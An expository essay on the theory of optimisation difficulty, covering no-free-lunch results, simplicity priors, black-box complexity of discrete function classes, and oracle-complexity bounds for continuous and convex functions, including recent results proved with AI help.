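- The first function, f, has its needle at the first input. A short program can say so, and its length has a fixed limit, c_f bits, however large N is.
- There are N needle functions but at most N/2 programs of length log2(N) − 1 or less, because the programs form a prefix code. So at least one needle function, g, has a complexity of at least log2(N) − 1.
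- Once log2(N) − 1 is greater than c_f, f is simpler than g and therefore more probable.
- Both functions have one 1 and N − 1 zeros, so the distribution is not block-uniform. By Igel and Toussaint's theorem, some methods must beat others.

If c_f were 50 bits, for example, the proof would apply to 52 or more switches. With 100 switches, g would have a complexity of at least 99 bits, and f would be at least 2^49 times as likely as g.

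This shows a difference under some measure of performance, but that measure might again be artificial. A second, longer proof covers the number of evaluations needed to find the maximum. It constructs a case where two untried inputs have different probabilities of being the maximum, so it matters which one the optimiser tries first.

### Why the advantage is limited

The universal distribution strongly favours regular functions. Everitt and colleagues prove that even under this distribution, the average number of evaluations a clever optimiser needs grows in proportion to the size of the search space.

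Their argument about computable optimisers uses a program called FINDWORST. It takes an optimiser's code, simulates the optimiser on every possible function from X to Y, and outputs a function on which the optimiser performs worst. Such a function always exists because every method produces every possible sequence of values on some function. When searching for a 1 in the table of eight functions, the order A, B, C does worst on 001, the order C, A, B on 010, and the adaptive method on 100. In general, an optimiser has to try all N inputs to find the maximum of its worst function.

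This worst function is simple, in the sense that a short program can output it. The program needs only the code of FINDWORST, the optimiser's own code and a few instructions to connect them. Its length, L bits, doesn't depend on N. The universal distribution therefore gives the worst function a probability of at least 2^(−L), so this one function adds at least 2^(−L) × N evaluations to the optimiser's average, a lower bound that doubles with each new switch.

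One possible objection is that FINDWORST is an absurd way to generate a function, because it would have to go through 2^1,024 functions for a machine with ten switches and two possible values. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the universal distribution gives a lot of weight to functions that no physical process could compute.

The second argument does not have this weakness. It is meant to cover incomputable optimisers, which FINDWORST cannot simulate and which matter in theory because the best possible optimiser for the universal distribution is incomputable. The argument uses needle functions, which are quick to compute. Describing one takes a fixed number of bits to say that it is a needle function, plus about log2(N) bits for the needle's location. Each of the N needle functions therefore has a probability of at least c/N, for some constant c > 0, and together they have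 a probability of at least c however large N is. Finding a needle takes (N+1)/2 evaluations on average, so every optimiser's average number of evaluations under the universal distribution is at least c(N+1)/2.

Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into these bounds, because the constants may be tiny. For an optimiser with a 100-bit description, the constant in the FINDWORST bound is of the order of 2^(−100). With 100 switches, N is 2^100, so the bound is about one evaluation, which rules out nothing. With 130 switches, the bound is about a billion evaluations. The results describe the limit as search spaces grow, and two optimisers can still differ greatly on any given space.

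The bounds also apply to the mean number of evaluations, which a few very hard functions can dominate. Suppose an optimiser with a hundred switches to set almost always finds the maximum within a hundred evaluations, but needs 2^99 on the remaining functions, which have a total probability of 2^(−50). Its mean is more than 500 trillion evaluations.

### Simple functions can be hard

These results rule out Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of how hard a function is to optimise. With a hundred switches, a needle function has a complexity of at most about 100 bits plus a constant, while a typical table of 0s and 1s has a complexity of about 2^100 bits. Yet the needle takes about 2^99 evaluations to find, while random search finds a maximum of the typical table in two draws on average, because half the settings have the value 1.

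A complex function can also be easy to optimise when it has only one maximum. For example, OneMax counts how many switches are on. Suppose a coin toss for each setting of the switches decides whether to add half a point to its value. Describing the function now takes an enormous table, but turning on a switch still always raises the value. Flipping switches one at a time, and keeping each change that raises the value, therefore leads to the setting with all of them on.

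Everitt and colleagues conclude that optimisation needs another criterion of difficulty, but are unsure what it should look like. In 2014, the year that paper first appeared, Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter proposed one for functions whose formula is known.

### Why simplicity works better for prediction

Solomonoff induction predicts each bit of a sequence by combining the predictions of all programs, giving shorter programs more weight. If a rival predictor has weight w in this mixture, the mixture assigns any sequence at least w times the probability that the rival assigns it. If loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the mixture's total loss is therefore at most log2(1/w) bits more than the rival's. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, stresses that this bound holds for every sequence. Against a rival with weight 2^(−100), the mixture loses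 at most 100 extra bits in total, however many predictions it makes.

A needle function shows how prediction differs from optimisation. If a Solomonoff predictor is shown the function's value for every setting of a hundred switches, one setting at a time, it soon predicts 0s and makes one large error, at the needle. Its total loss is at most about 100 bits plus a constant. But an optimiser has to choose which settings to try, and correctly predicting 0s doesn't help it find the 1.

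Everitt and colleagues attribute the difference to the optimiser's need to choose between learning about the function and trying the input that looks best. Prediction can also depend on which examples the learner sees. Lattimore and Hutter describe sixteen four-bit inputs, each labelled with its first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight labels sees eight 0s, concludes that the label is always 0, and gets all the others wrong. If coin tosses decide which labels it sees, it will very likely find the right rule.

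Sterkenburg points out that Solomonoff's predictor is incomputable and that its predictions depend on the choice of universal machine. Any computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. One can construct such a sequence, in a way similar to FINDWORST, by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains the predictor's success, since the guarantee holds because the mixture gives some weight to every rival. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reports no known theorem that connects the simplicity of individual models to how well they generalise.

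Ebtekar and colleagues address the problem of choosing a machine by letting the programs use all the information already available, such as a snapshot of the web. An alternative can then do substantially better only if its code contains further information about the data. This makes the choice of machine less arbitrary, but it would help an optimiser find a needle only if the available information gave some clue to its location.

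### How many choices must be right at once

A recent result on program search suggests that *coupling width* is a more useful criterion than simplicity. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) studies searches for a program that generates a given sequence, where the optimiser learns only each candidate's score. A candidate has several *fields*, such as which operation to use at each step. The coupling width is the largest number of fields that must all change together to improve the score, where changing only some of them has no effect. In the worst case, the number of candidates the optimiser must score grows exponentially with this width.

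One of Silva's examples has k unknown fields with two options each, coupled in groups of κ. The best possible method needs 1 + (k/κ)(2^κ − 1)/2 queries on average. With 20 fields, there are always 20 unknown bits, but the average is 11 queries if each field affects the score separately, 63 if the fields are coupled in groups of five, and about 524,000 if all 20 are coupled, which is the case of a needle function.

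Silva also proves a "conservation law" that holds for individual problems, whereas the no free lunch theorems concern averages over problems. Each bit of structural knowledge built into the search can at most halve the number of candidates that remain to be scored. The bits of knowledge and the bits of remaining search must add up to nearly the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence. This seems to restore the link between complexity and difficulty, but only if a single program reproduces the sequence exactly and the score shows only whether a candidate does so. These conditions again make the score a needle function.

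The law also applies only to methods that rely on the score. In a related example, all the fields are coupled and together encode a hidden binary number. A search by score needs at least (2^k + 1)/2 queries on average, but a method that reads the sequence itself can work out the number from the first term, with a few arithmetic operations per field.

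## Counting evaluations on discrete black boxes

When every function is equally likely, all optimisers that avoid repeats do equally well on average. On most narrower classes some do better than others, so one can ask how few evaluations the best possible optimiser would need. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, made this the basis of *black-box complexity*. For a class F of functions, it is

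inf over A of ( sup over f in F of E[T(A, f)] )

T(A, f) is the number of evaluations optimiser A makes on function f, up to and including the first one at a maximum. E averages over A's random choices. The sup (in effect, the largest value) picks the function on which A does worst, and the inf (in effect, the smallest) picks the optimiser whose worst result is best. The optimiser knows the class but not which function from it is in the box.

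The count stops at the first maximum even if the optimiser can't tell that it has found one. Droste and colleagues had general-purpose search methods in mind, which rarely prove that an answer is optimal.

Trying all N inputs in random order takes (N+1)/2 evaluations on average, so no class has a higher complexity. Needle functions reach this limit. Lower bounds are harder to prove than upper bounds because they have to cover every possible optimiser.

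### Yao's principle

To prove lower bounds, researchers usually use a principle that Andrew Yao published in 1977. It lets them study deterministic optimisers on a random function instead of randomised optimisers on their worst function.

A randomised optimiser is equivalent to a deterministic one chosen at random. If every deterministic optimiser needs at least c evaluations on average when the function is drawn from a given probability distribution over the class, then so does every randomised one. Each randomised optimiser must therefore need at least c evaluations on average for some function in the class, so the black-box complexity is at least c. The standard version of the principle requires finitely many functions and deterministic optimisers.

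For example, if the three needle functions on inputs A, B and C are equally likely, every fixed order finds the needle in two evaluations on average, so no randomised method can guarantee an average below two on all three. Trying the inputs in random order achieves exactly two. A poorly chosen distribution gives a valid but weaker bound. If the needle is at A half the time and at B and C a quarter of the time each, the best order averages 1.75 evaluations.

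### Finding a hidden setting

Suppose a machine has n switches, each with one right position, and the function's value is the number of switches in the right position. The *OneMax* class contains one such function for each of the 2^n possible hidden settings. The function that counts 1s is the one whose right positions are all "on". Finding the hidden setting is equivalent to playing Mastermind with two colours, as noted in *Multi-parameter Control for the (1+(λ,λ))-GA on OneMax via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

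Counting information gives a lower bound. The optimiser needs n bits of information, and each evaluation provides at most log2(n+1) bits because its value is one of n + 1 numbers, so the optimiser needs at least roughly n/log2(n+1) evaluations. To prove this, Droste and colleagues represent a deterministic optimiser as a tree, with an input at each node and a branch for each possible value. Each of the 2^n settings must appear somewhere in the tree, since each is the maximum of some function. A tree with at most n + 1 branches per node doesn't have room for them all near the root. With Yao's principle, this gives a bound of 15 evaluations for 100 switches.

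That figure is too optimistic, because it treats all 101 values as possible and equally likely at every step. Buzdalov, Doerr and Kever point out in *The Unrestricted Black-Box Complexity of Jump Functions* that after the first evaluation the optimiser can predict whether each later value will be odd or even. That leaves at most 51 possible values, and repeating the count with 51 raises the bound to 18. The values are also not equally likely, since about 96% of random settings have between 40 and 60 switches right. The value of a random setting therefore carries about 4.4 bits on average instead of 6.7.

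A crude strategy comes close to these bounds. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1963 that the optimiser can evaluate random settings, ignore the values until the end, and then work out which hidden setting fits them all. If a wrong candidate differs from the hidden setting at 40 switches, a random setting gives the same value for both only if it agrees with each of them at exactly 20 of those 40, which has a probability of about 12.5%. The chance that such a candidate fits all of 35 random evaluations is about 3 × 10^−32. There are about 1.4 × 10^28 such candidates, so on average 0.0004 of them fit. Including the candidates at all other distances brings this average to about 0.003. After 35 random evaluations there is therefore a 99.7% chance that only one setting fits, and the 36th evaluation confirms it.

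If all the questions are fixed in advance, the number needed for n switches approaches 2n/log2(n), which is about 30 when n is 100. Work on weighing coins showed this in the 1960s, as *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space* (2026) recounts. An optimiser that chooses each question using earlier values might need only half as many. Buzdalov and colleagues described this factor of two as an open problem in 2016, more than fifty years after Erdős and Rényi raised it.

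Practical search methods are much slower. The *(1+1) evolutionary algorithm*, the simplest of those that imitate mutation and selection, starts from a random setting. At each step it copies the current setting, flips each switch in the copy with probability 1/n, and keeps the copy unless its value is lower. When d switches are wrong, a step flips one wrong switch and nothing else with probability about d/(en), where e is about 2.718. Such a step therefore takes about en/d evaluations to occur, which is about 270 for the last wrong switch out of 100. Adding up these waits gives about e·n·ln n evaluations, or 1,252 for 100 switches. The true average is nearer 1,070, because about half the switches start out right and some steps correct two at once.

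| Method or bound, for OneMax with 100 switches | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for every optimiser | 18 |
| Random settings, then deduction | about 36 |
| Flipping each switch in turn and keeping improvements | at most 101 |
| Flipping one random switch at a time and keeping improvements | about 449 |
| (1+1) evolutionary algorithm | about 1,070 |

### Restricting how new inputs are made

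A lower bound of 18 is little help in predicting how an evolutionary algorithm will perform, so Lehre and Witt (2010) proposed a narrower model in *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation*. The optimiser starts at a random setting and makes each new one by *unbiased variation*, a procedure that treats all switches alike and treats "on" and "off" alike. They argue that the coding of a problem is often arbitrary, so the search shouldn't depend on whether an engineer records a high temperature as 1 or 0, or assigns it to the first switch or the last.

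If each new setting comes from a single earlier one, the optimiser can choose only how many switches to flip, and it picks the switches at random. This *unary* version of the model covers local search, simulated annealing (which sometimes accepts a worse setting to escape a local maximum) and evolutionary algorithms that use only mutation. It excludes methods that combine two settings, as well as ant colony and particle swarm methods.

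Lehre and Witt prove that any function with a single maximum takes at least order n log n evaluations in this model. Near the maximum, almost every switch the optimiser flips was already right. When d switches are wrong, the expected progress per evaluation is at most proportional to d/n, so progress slows as d shrinks. For OneMax, Doerr reports a much more precise result of n ln n − cn, ignoring smaller terms, with c between 0.25 and 0.27. That is about 434 evaluations for 100 switches, so flipping one random switch at a time is within about 4% of the best possible method of this kind.

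The unary unbiased model also gives a single function a meaningful complexity, which the unrestricted model doesn't, because an unrestricted optimiser can be designed to query the function's maximum first. A unary unbiased optimiser can't choose which bits to flip, so it needs at least order n log n evaluations to optimise a function with a single maximum, even if its designer knows where that maximum is.

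Lehre and Witt initially conjectured that OneMax would still take order n log n evaluations when a method can combine two settings, but Doerr describes such a method that needs about 2n, or about 200 for 100 switches. It keeps two settings that agree on every switch already solved and differ on all the others. At each step it picks one of the two at random and flips a switch on which they differ. Half the time this improves the setting, and the two then agree on one more switch.

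Researchers have turned some of these specialised constructions into more general optimisers. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) borrows one from a proof about *LeadingOnes*, a class of functions whose value is the number of switches set correctly before the first wrong one, in an order the optimiser doesn't know. Given two settings, one better than the other, the optimiser repeatedly mixes them and keeps any mixture that still beats the worse one. This soon narrows the difference down to the switch responsible for the improvement. The algorithm was by far the most efficient of those tested on LeadingOnes, but not generally the best on other functions.

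### Values, rankings and memory

Many optimisers use values only to decide which of two inputs is better. Whether they need more evaluations as a result depends on the class. For OneMax, Doerr reports that the complexity stays at order n/log n even if the optimiser receives only the ranking of its settings. With enough random settings, the one in the middle of the ranking almost certainly has half the switches right, and every number of correct switches near half occurs at least once. The optimiser can therefore convert most ranks back into values.

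In the *BinaryValue* class, the switches carry the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the value is the total weight of the switches in the right position. The optimiser knows neither the right positions nor which switch carries which weight. A single value, written in binary, shows which weights are on correctly set switches. If the optimiser then flips half the switches, the digits that change correspond to the weights on those switches. Seven such splits are enough to match 100 weights to 100 switches, so the whole task takes at most nine evaluations, or about log2(n) + 2 for n switches.

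An optimiser that sees only rankings needs more than 99 evaluations. When it compares two settings, the result depends only on the heaviest switch on which they differ, so it learns whether that one switch is right. A ranking of t settings is equivalent to t − 1 comparisons between neighbours, so it gives at most t − 1 bits. Flipping one switch at a time takes at most 101 evaluations, so the lower bound is nearly exact.

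Limits on memory can matter even more, or not at all. Doerr shows that OneMax still takes order n/log n evaluations if the optimiser can remember only one setting and its value. But suppose there are 100 switches, and the values at two known settings together reveal where the maximum is, while either value alone reveals nothing about it. An optimiser that can remember both values finds the maximum in three evaluations, while one that can remember only one of them needs at least about 2^99 on average.

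### Misleading values and long paths

A *trap function* has values that lead away from its maximum. In the version Droste and colleagues analyse, the value is the number of switches that are on, except at one secret setting, where it is 2n. The values at the other settings don't depend on which setting is secret, so they provide no information about where it is. The complexity is therefore (2^n + 1)/2, the same as for a needle function. Silva cites this result alongside the lower bound based on coupling width, which also applies to every method that receives only scores.

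A trap can take the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm far longer to optimise than a needle. With ten switches and a secret setting of all off, the algorithm usually climbs to all on. It then has to flip all ten switches at once, which takes ten billion evaluations on average, while random guessing takes 1,024. But if the maximum is known to be always at the opposite end from the local maximum, an optimiser can flip every switch deliberately and reach it with one more evaluation.

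He, Chen and Yao (2012), in *On the Easiest and Hardest Fitness Functions*, precisely define what makes a function misleading for (1+1) algorithms that accept only improvements. Among functions with the same maxima, the hardest are those whose value, except at the maxima, falls as the algorithm's expected remaining time gets shorter, and the easiest are those whose value rises. Because the definition uses the algorithm's own expected time rather than the number of wrong switches, the easiest function for one algorithm can be the hardest for another.

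A function can also be hard to optimise when it has no local maxima to get stuck on. In a *unimodal* function, every setting except the maximum can be improved by flipping a single switch. Droste and colleagues prove that the complexity of this class still grows exponentially. They construct a long random path through the settings, where each step flips one switch and raises the value. From settings off the path, improvements lead back to its start. An optimiser that follows the path always makes progress, but the path can be extremely long, and the optimiser is very unlikely to find a useful shortcut.

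The scoring method can change a problem's complexity just as much. Suppose the task is to connect 99 towns to a depot by the shortest routes, and the optimiser proposes whole networks. If each evaluation returns only the total distance, counted as infinite when any road in the network doesn't exist, the class includes needle functions, where only one of about 10^196 networks has a finite total. Doerr reports that 99 evaluations are enough if each one returns every town's distance separately.

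### Jump functions

A *Jump function* is a OneMax function with the values near its maximum hidden. The value is 0 whenever between one and k − 1 switches are wrong, and also whenever fewer than k are right. An ordinary optimiser climbs until k switches are wrong and then has to flip exactly those k at once, which takes order n^k evaluations. With 100 switches and k = 4, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm waits about 260 million evaluations for this one step. (Some papers number k one lower, so that the same function takes order n^(k+1).)

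Doerr, Kötzing and Winzen (2011), in *Too Fast Unbiased Black-Box Algorithms*, solve Jump functions in order n log n evaluations for any fixed k, using only unary unbiased variation. Their method recovers the hidden values. Suppose 97 of 100 switches are right, but the function returns 0 instead of the number right. Flipping three random switches hits only right ones 91% of the time, which leaves 94 right, a visible value. Any other outcome leaves more than 94 right. The lowest visible value from five attempts is therefore almost certain to be 94, and adding 3 gives the hidden count of 97. The optimiser can then proceed as it would on OneMax. Flipping one random switch at a time takes about 449 steps, so even at six evaluations per step the total is about 2,700.

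Hiding more values makes little difference. In the most extreme version with an even number of switches, every value is 0 except at the maximum and at settings with exactly half the switches right. Buzdalov and colleagues prove that the best unrestricted optimiser still needs only n evaluations plus a term of order √n.

The method works because the maximum lies at the centre of the hidden region, so the optimiser can work out its location from the visible values around the region. The computer scientist Thomas Jansen proposed a version in which the maximum can be anywhere in that region. The optimiser then has to try the region's points one by one, which takes about 83,000 evaluations on average for 100 switches and k = 4. I think this version is closer to what people usually mean by a difficult jump. The standard version's low complexity depends on the optimiser knowing that the hidden region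 is symmetrical, which someone facing a real machine would rarely know.

### Free computing

Because black-box complexity excludes computation between evaluations, it can be small even for NP-hard problems, such as finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances. The optimiser uses a modest number of evaluations to identify the instance and then solves it by computation, however long this takes.

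Even an optimiser restricted to unbiased variation can solve an NP-hard problem in few evaluations, because the count leaves out other computation. Doerr and colleagues show this for the task of dividing n objects of different weights into two piles whose totals are as close as possible. Their unary unbiased optimiser determines the weights by moving objects between the piles, computes the best division, and then moves the objects into place, all within order n log n evaluations.

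An AI system found the same loophole in 2026. In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) had Claude models design black-box optimisers and prove bounds on their expected number of evaluations in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One task was *vertex cover*, choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link has at least one chosen end. The function's value showed only whether a choice covered all the links and how many points it used. This is enough to test whether two points are linked, because they are if choosing all the other points fails to give a cover. The agent's optimiser learned the whole network by testing pairs, then computed the smallest cover with no further evaluations. The proved bound on expected evaluations is of order n³, although the problem is NP-hard.

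An optimiser can sometimes learn the instance first without shifting the work into computation that the evaluation count leaves out. In another of Lehre's tasks, the points form a ring in an unknown order, and the goal is to choose as many as possible without choosing two neighbours. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm takes exponential time. The agent's optimiser tests pairs to find which points are neighbours, then follows the ring and chooses every second point. This takes order n² evaluations and hardly any other computing.

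Droste and colleagues suggest allowing only polynomial computing time between evaluations. This rules out the vertex cover trick, as far as anyone knows, but still allows the ring method. Doerr prefers to measure evaluations and computing time separately, which seems better for assessing a particular function because an assessor can then report both.

### Choosing a model

The most important choice is the class, which should contain every function that the optimiser can't rule out in advance. The assessor can then combine any restrictions that the optimiser obeys. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, for example, remembers one setting, uses only comparisons and makes unary unbiased changes. Each added restriction can raise the lower bound, but the bound then applies to fewer optimisers.

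| What the optimiser does | Model that fits |
|---|---|
| Uses all past values and reasons about them freely, or works in an unknown way | Unrestricted |
| The same, but with limited computing between evaluations | Time-restricted |
| Uses only the order of the values | Ranking-based |
| Flips random switches in one earlier setting | Unary unbiased |
| Mixes two earlier settings without favouring any switch | Binary unbiased |
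| Remembers only a few settings | Memory-restricted |
| Always keeps the best settings found and discards the rest | Elitist |

A person or a language model that can look back over all the results belongs in the first or second row, even if it usually works by trial and error. Bounds from the lower rows would underestimate what it could do.

The clearest sign of a wrong choice is an optimiser that needs fewer evaluations than the lower bound. A technician who flips 100 switches from left to right solves OneMax in at most 101 evaluations, well below the 434 of the unary unbiased model, because the technician keeps track of which switches are done and that model doesn't allow it. Another sign is a complexity far below what practical optimisers achieve, as with Jump functions. The class is too narrow if the method behind the upper bound relies on information about the class that the real optimiser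 wouldn't have, and the model needs a time limit if the method relies on an enormous calculation.

Some lower bounds apply only to deterministic optimisers, and a randomised optimiser can need far fewer evaluations than these bounds. The gap is small on LeadingOnes, where deterministic optimisers need order n log n evaluations and randomised ones need order n log log n. But *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes classes of search problems on which a deterministic method can need exponentially more evaluations than a randomised one that occasionally misses a solution.

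## Counting evaluations and gradients for continuous functions

A machine with ten on-off switches has 1,024 settings, but one with ten dials has infinitely many, so no optimiser can try them all. The usual target is instead a value within ε of the maximum. For arbitrary functions, no optimiser can guarantee reaching even this target, because a single high point could be at any of infinitely many places. Theorists therefore begin by limiting how steep the function can be. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant L if moving a distance r never changes its value by more than L × r.

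### Limited steepness

Suppose each of d dials runs from 0 to 1, and the distance between two settings is the largest difference on any one dial. A grid search divides this space into cubes with sides of 2ε/L and evaluates the centre of each. The best setting is within ε/L of some centre, so the best centre's value is within ε of the maximum. This takes (L/2ε)^d evaluations. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and ten dials, the grid has 50 cubes along each dial and 50^10, or about 10^17, in total.

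No method can do essentially better in the worst case. Suppose every evaluation returns 0, and the optimiser then stops and names a setting as its answer. Draw a cube with sides of 2ε/L centred on each setting it evaluated or named. If there are fewer than (L/2ε)^d cubes, they can't fill the space, so some setting c is more than ε/L away from all their centres. A function that rises at slope L to a peak slightly higher than ε at c, and is 0 everywhere else, would have returned the same zeros, but its value at the optimiser's answer is more than ε below its maximum.

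Choosing settings at random doesn't help much. If the bump is equally likely to be in any of the cubes, finding it is a needle search, and by Yao's principle a randomised method still has to check about half the cubes on average.

Knowing the *gradient*, the list of slopes for all the dials, doesn't remove the problem either. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) cites a result by Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin that, for functions whose first p derivatives are all Lipschitz, the worst-case number of queries grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(d/p), even if each query returns every derivative. With ten dials (d = 10), p = 2 and ε = 0.01, that is of the order of 10^10 queries.

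### Convex functions

Convex functions don't require this exponential number of evaluations. A function is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as in a bowl. Researchers usually state results about convex functions in terms of minimisation.

A gradient gives much more information about a convex function, because the whole graph lies on or above the tangent plane at any point. No setting on the uphill side of that point can have a lower value than the point itself, so one query eliminates everything on that side. The *centre-of-gravity method* queries the centre of mass of the remaining region, and each query removes at least 37% of the region's volume. In one dimension this is the bisection that Nemirovski analysed.

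Suppose the function's values span a range of at most 1. Shrinking the whole search space towards the minimum by a factor of ε gives a copy with ε^d times the original volume, and by convexity the value at every setting in the copy is within ε of the minimum. Once the remaining region is smaller than this copy, some query must have eliminated part of the copy. The setting at that query was at least as good as those it eliminated, so its value is also within ε of the minimum. With ten dials and ε = 0.01, reaching this accuracy takes about 100 gradients, compared with 10^17 evaluations for the grid.

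The number of gradients this method needs grows in proportion to d, which is a problem when d is in the millions. Carmon and colleagues also give the best possible rates that don't depend on d. If D is the distance from the starting point to the minimum, the number of gradients for a convex Lipschitz function is of order L²D²/ε², or 10,000 when L = D = 1 and ε = 0.01. A convex function needs fewer gradients if it is *smooth*, which means its gradient changes by at most β × r over a distance r. The number is then of order √β × D/√ε, or 10 when β = D = 1 and ε = 0.01.

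### The condition number

A function is *strongly convex* if it curves upwards by at least some amount μ > 0 in every direction. For a smooth, strongly convex function, the *condition number* κ = β/μ compares the sharpest curvature with the gentlest. A round bowl has κ = 1, and a long, narrow valley has a large κ.

For example, f(x, y) = ½x² + 5,000y² has β = 10,000 and μ = 1, so κ = 10,000. *Gradient descent* multiplies the gradient by a step size and subtracts the result from the current setting. The standard step size is 1/β, because a step size above 2/β would make the method bounce between the valley's steep sides, moving further from the floor each time. With the standard step size, y reaches 0 immediately, but x shrinks by only 0.01% per step. From a start on the valley floor, it takes about 69,000 steps to reduce the value to a millionth of its initial level. The general guarantee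 for gradient descent is κ × ln(1/ε) steps, where ε is now the fraction of the initial gap that remains, which gives about 138,000 steps here.

Yurii Nesterov's 1983 method adds momentum. Before each gradient step, it repeats a fraction of its last move (98% when κ is 10,000). It needs about 920 steps in the same valley. Its general guarantee is about √κ × ln(1/ε) steps, or roughly 1,400.

The proof that the √κ is unavoidable uses a function that links the dials in a chain, so that each dial's slope depends only on its own position and those of its neighbours. All the dials start at 0, where only the first has a slope. *Descending Everest, Part I* (2026) uses a chain of this kind, in which each query reveals at most one new dial. In Nesterov's strongly convex version, the best positions are q, q², q³ and so on, where q = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1). After k gradients, the dials the optimiser has not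 reached still contribute a fraction q^(2k) of the initial squared distance from the minimum.

For κ = 10,000, q is 99/101, so each gradient can reduce the squared distance by at most about 4%. Reducing it to a millionth of its starting value takes at least 345 gradients. An optimiser could try to skip ahead by moving later dials without waiting for their slopes. *Descending Everest, Part I* prevents this by rotating the chain within a larger space, so the optimiser has no information about which directions the later dials correspond to.

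This lower bound applies only when there are more variables than queries. The valley above has two variables and a linear gradient, so three gradients are enough to work out its formula and calculate the minimum. The condition number also depends on the units of the variables. If z = 100y, the same function is ½x² + ½z², which has κ = 1, and gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step. A large κ therefore makes a function hard for methods that can't find a better scale for the variables.

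### Values without gradients

An optimiser that receives only function values can estimate a gradient by changing each of the d inputs slightly, which takes about d extra evaluations. For convex Lipschitz functions, a method that Vladimir Protasov published in 1996 takes on the order of d² evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best lower bound was only of order d, and for thirty years nobody knew whether an optimiser could use far fewer than d² evaluations.

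Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, proved that deterministic methods without gradients need at least on the order of d²/log d evaluations when the target accuracy is a small constant divided by √d. On the order of d gradients are enough for the same accuracy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, about a thousand gradients are enough for 1,000 dials, whereas methods without them need about a million evaluations. The proof sets the constant in the accuracy to 10^(−7), so it does not apply to coarse targets.

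Counting information gave a lower bound for OneMax, but it doesn't work here because an exact real number can carry unlimited information. Kerger instead uses functions that are each the maximum of d/2 linear functions with partly unknown slopes. Every answer leaves many slopes possible, and after too few queries, two functions with minima far apart still fit all the answers. Any setting the optimiser returns is then wrong for at least one of them.

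Kerger credits GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, an OpenAI model, with solving the problem. The model's first proof took 148 minutes and covered only much finer accuracies. A second run of 230 minutes extended the proof. Kerger has checked the first version in Lean.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Colombo* that an AI research system of that name has since found optimal or nearly optimal bounds in more than fifty settings. The system runs on GPT-5.6 Sol and works on upper and lower bounds at the same time, looking for faster methods on the functions that seem hardest and for harder functions on which the best methods fail.

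One of its results is that, for smooth convex functions at moderate accuracy, deterministic methods that receive only function values need about d times as many queries as they would with gradients. Estimating each gradient from about d values is therefore essentially the best strategy. Within two weeks, another team extended this result to randomised methods and a wider range of accuracies.

Colombo also found a faster method for minimising the average of N convex functions of d variables when each query evaluates only one function. At high accuracy, the number of queries falls from order Nd² to order d² + dN, ignoring logarithms. For a thousand functions of a hundred variables, it falls from ten million to 110,000.

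AI's contribution varies between papers. In *Near-Optimal Quantum Lower Bounds for Convex Optimization via Fourier Rank* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol produced an essentially complete proof, which the authors checked and rewrote. The main results of *Nearly-Tight Oracle Complexity of Packing and Covering Linear Programs* (2026) first came from a long series of prompts, with the authors supplying ideas and proof outlines. For *The First-Order Oracle Complexity of Lipschitz Convex Optimization in Nondual Settings* (2026), people supplied many of the main ideas, and AI sped up the calculations and some proofs. Gaps between bounds listed in older surveys may since have closed.

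### Small gradients and global optima

If a function isn't convex, researchers often aim for a nearly *stationary point*, where the length of the gradient is at most ε. Gradient descent finds one in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the number of dials. With a step size of 1/β, each step lowers the value by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2β, which is more than ε²/(2β) while the gradient is longer than ε. If the starting value is Δ above the minimum, there can be at most 2βΔ/ε² such steps. With β = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 20,000 steps.

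Carmon and colleagues prove that the order ε^(−2) is the best possible for this class, even for randomised methods that receive all derivatives. The number of variables in their hard functions grows with the number of queries. Other methods can need fewer queries when there are few variables. With two variables and ε = 0.01, a grid search by Stephen Vavasis takes on the order of 100 queries instead of 10,000.

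Descent methods can also be faster if the function's curvature changes gradually. Methods from 2017 need about ε^(−7/4) gradients if there is a limit on how fast the second derivatives change, and about ε^(−5/3) if there is also a limit on how fast the third derivatives change. The lower bounds from that year were about ε^(−12/7) and ε^(−8/5). For ε = 0.0001 and ignoring constants, the method for the first case needs 10 million gradients, and the lower bound is 7.2 million.

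*Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhou, 2026) raised both lower bounds to match the methods, using a chain of blocks that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro helped to find. The result covers deterministic methods, and Zhang and colleagues then used Colombo to extend it to randomised ones. They also showed that limits on any finite number of higher derivatives can't bring the exponent below 5/3 if the bound has to hold for any number of variables.

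None of this measures how hard it is to find a global optimum. The hidden-bump function has a gradient of zero everywhere outside its bump, so an optimiser searching for a point with a small gradient will almost certainly succeed on its first query, even though finding the bump may take 10^17 evaluations.

A function can be hard to minimise even if its only stationary point is the global minimum, because the gradient can be tiny at points where the function is still far above its minimum. Carmon and colleagues give the example of the Chebyshev-Rosenbrock function, where methods that choose each step by searching along a line need exponentially many steps.

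### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

Descent is guaranteed to approach the global minimum quickly if the gradient is large wherever the value is far above that minimum. The *Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition*, named after two mathematicians who published it separately in 1963, makes this precise:

½ × |gradient at x|² ≥ μ × (f(x) − min f), for every x and some μ > 0

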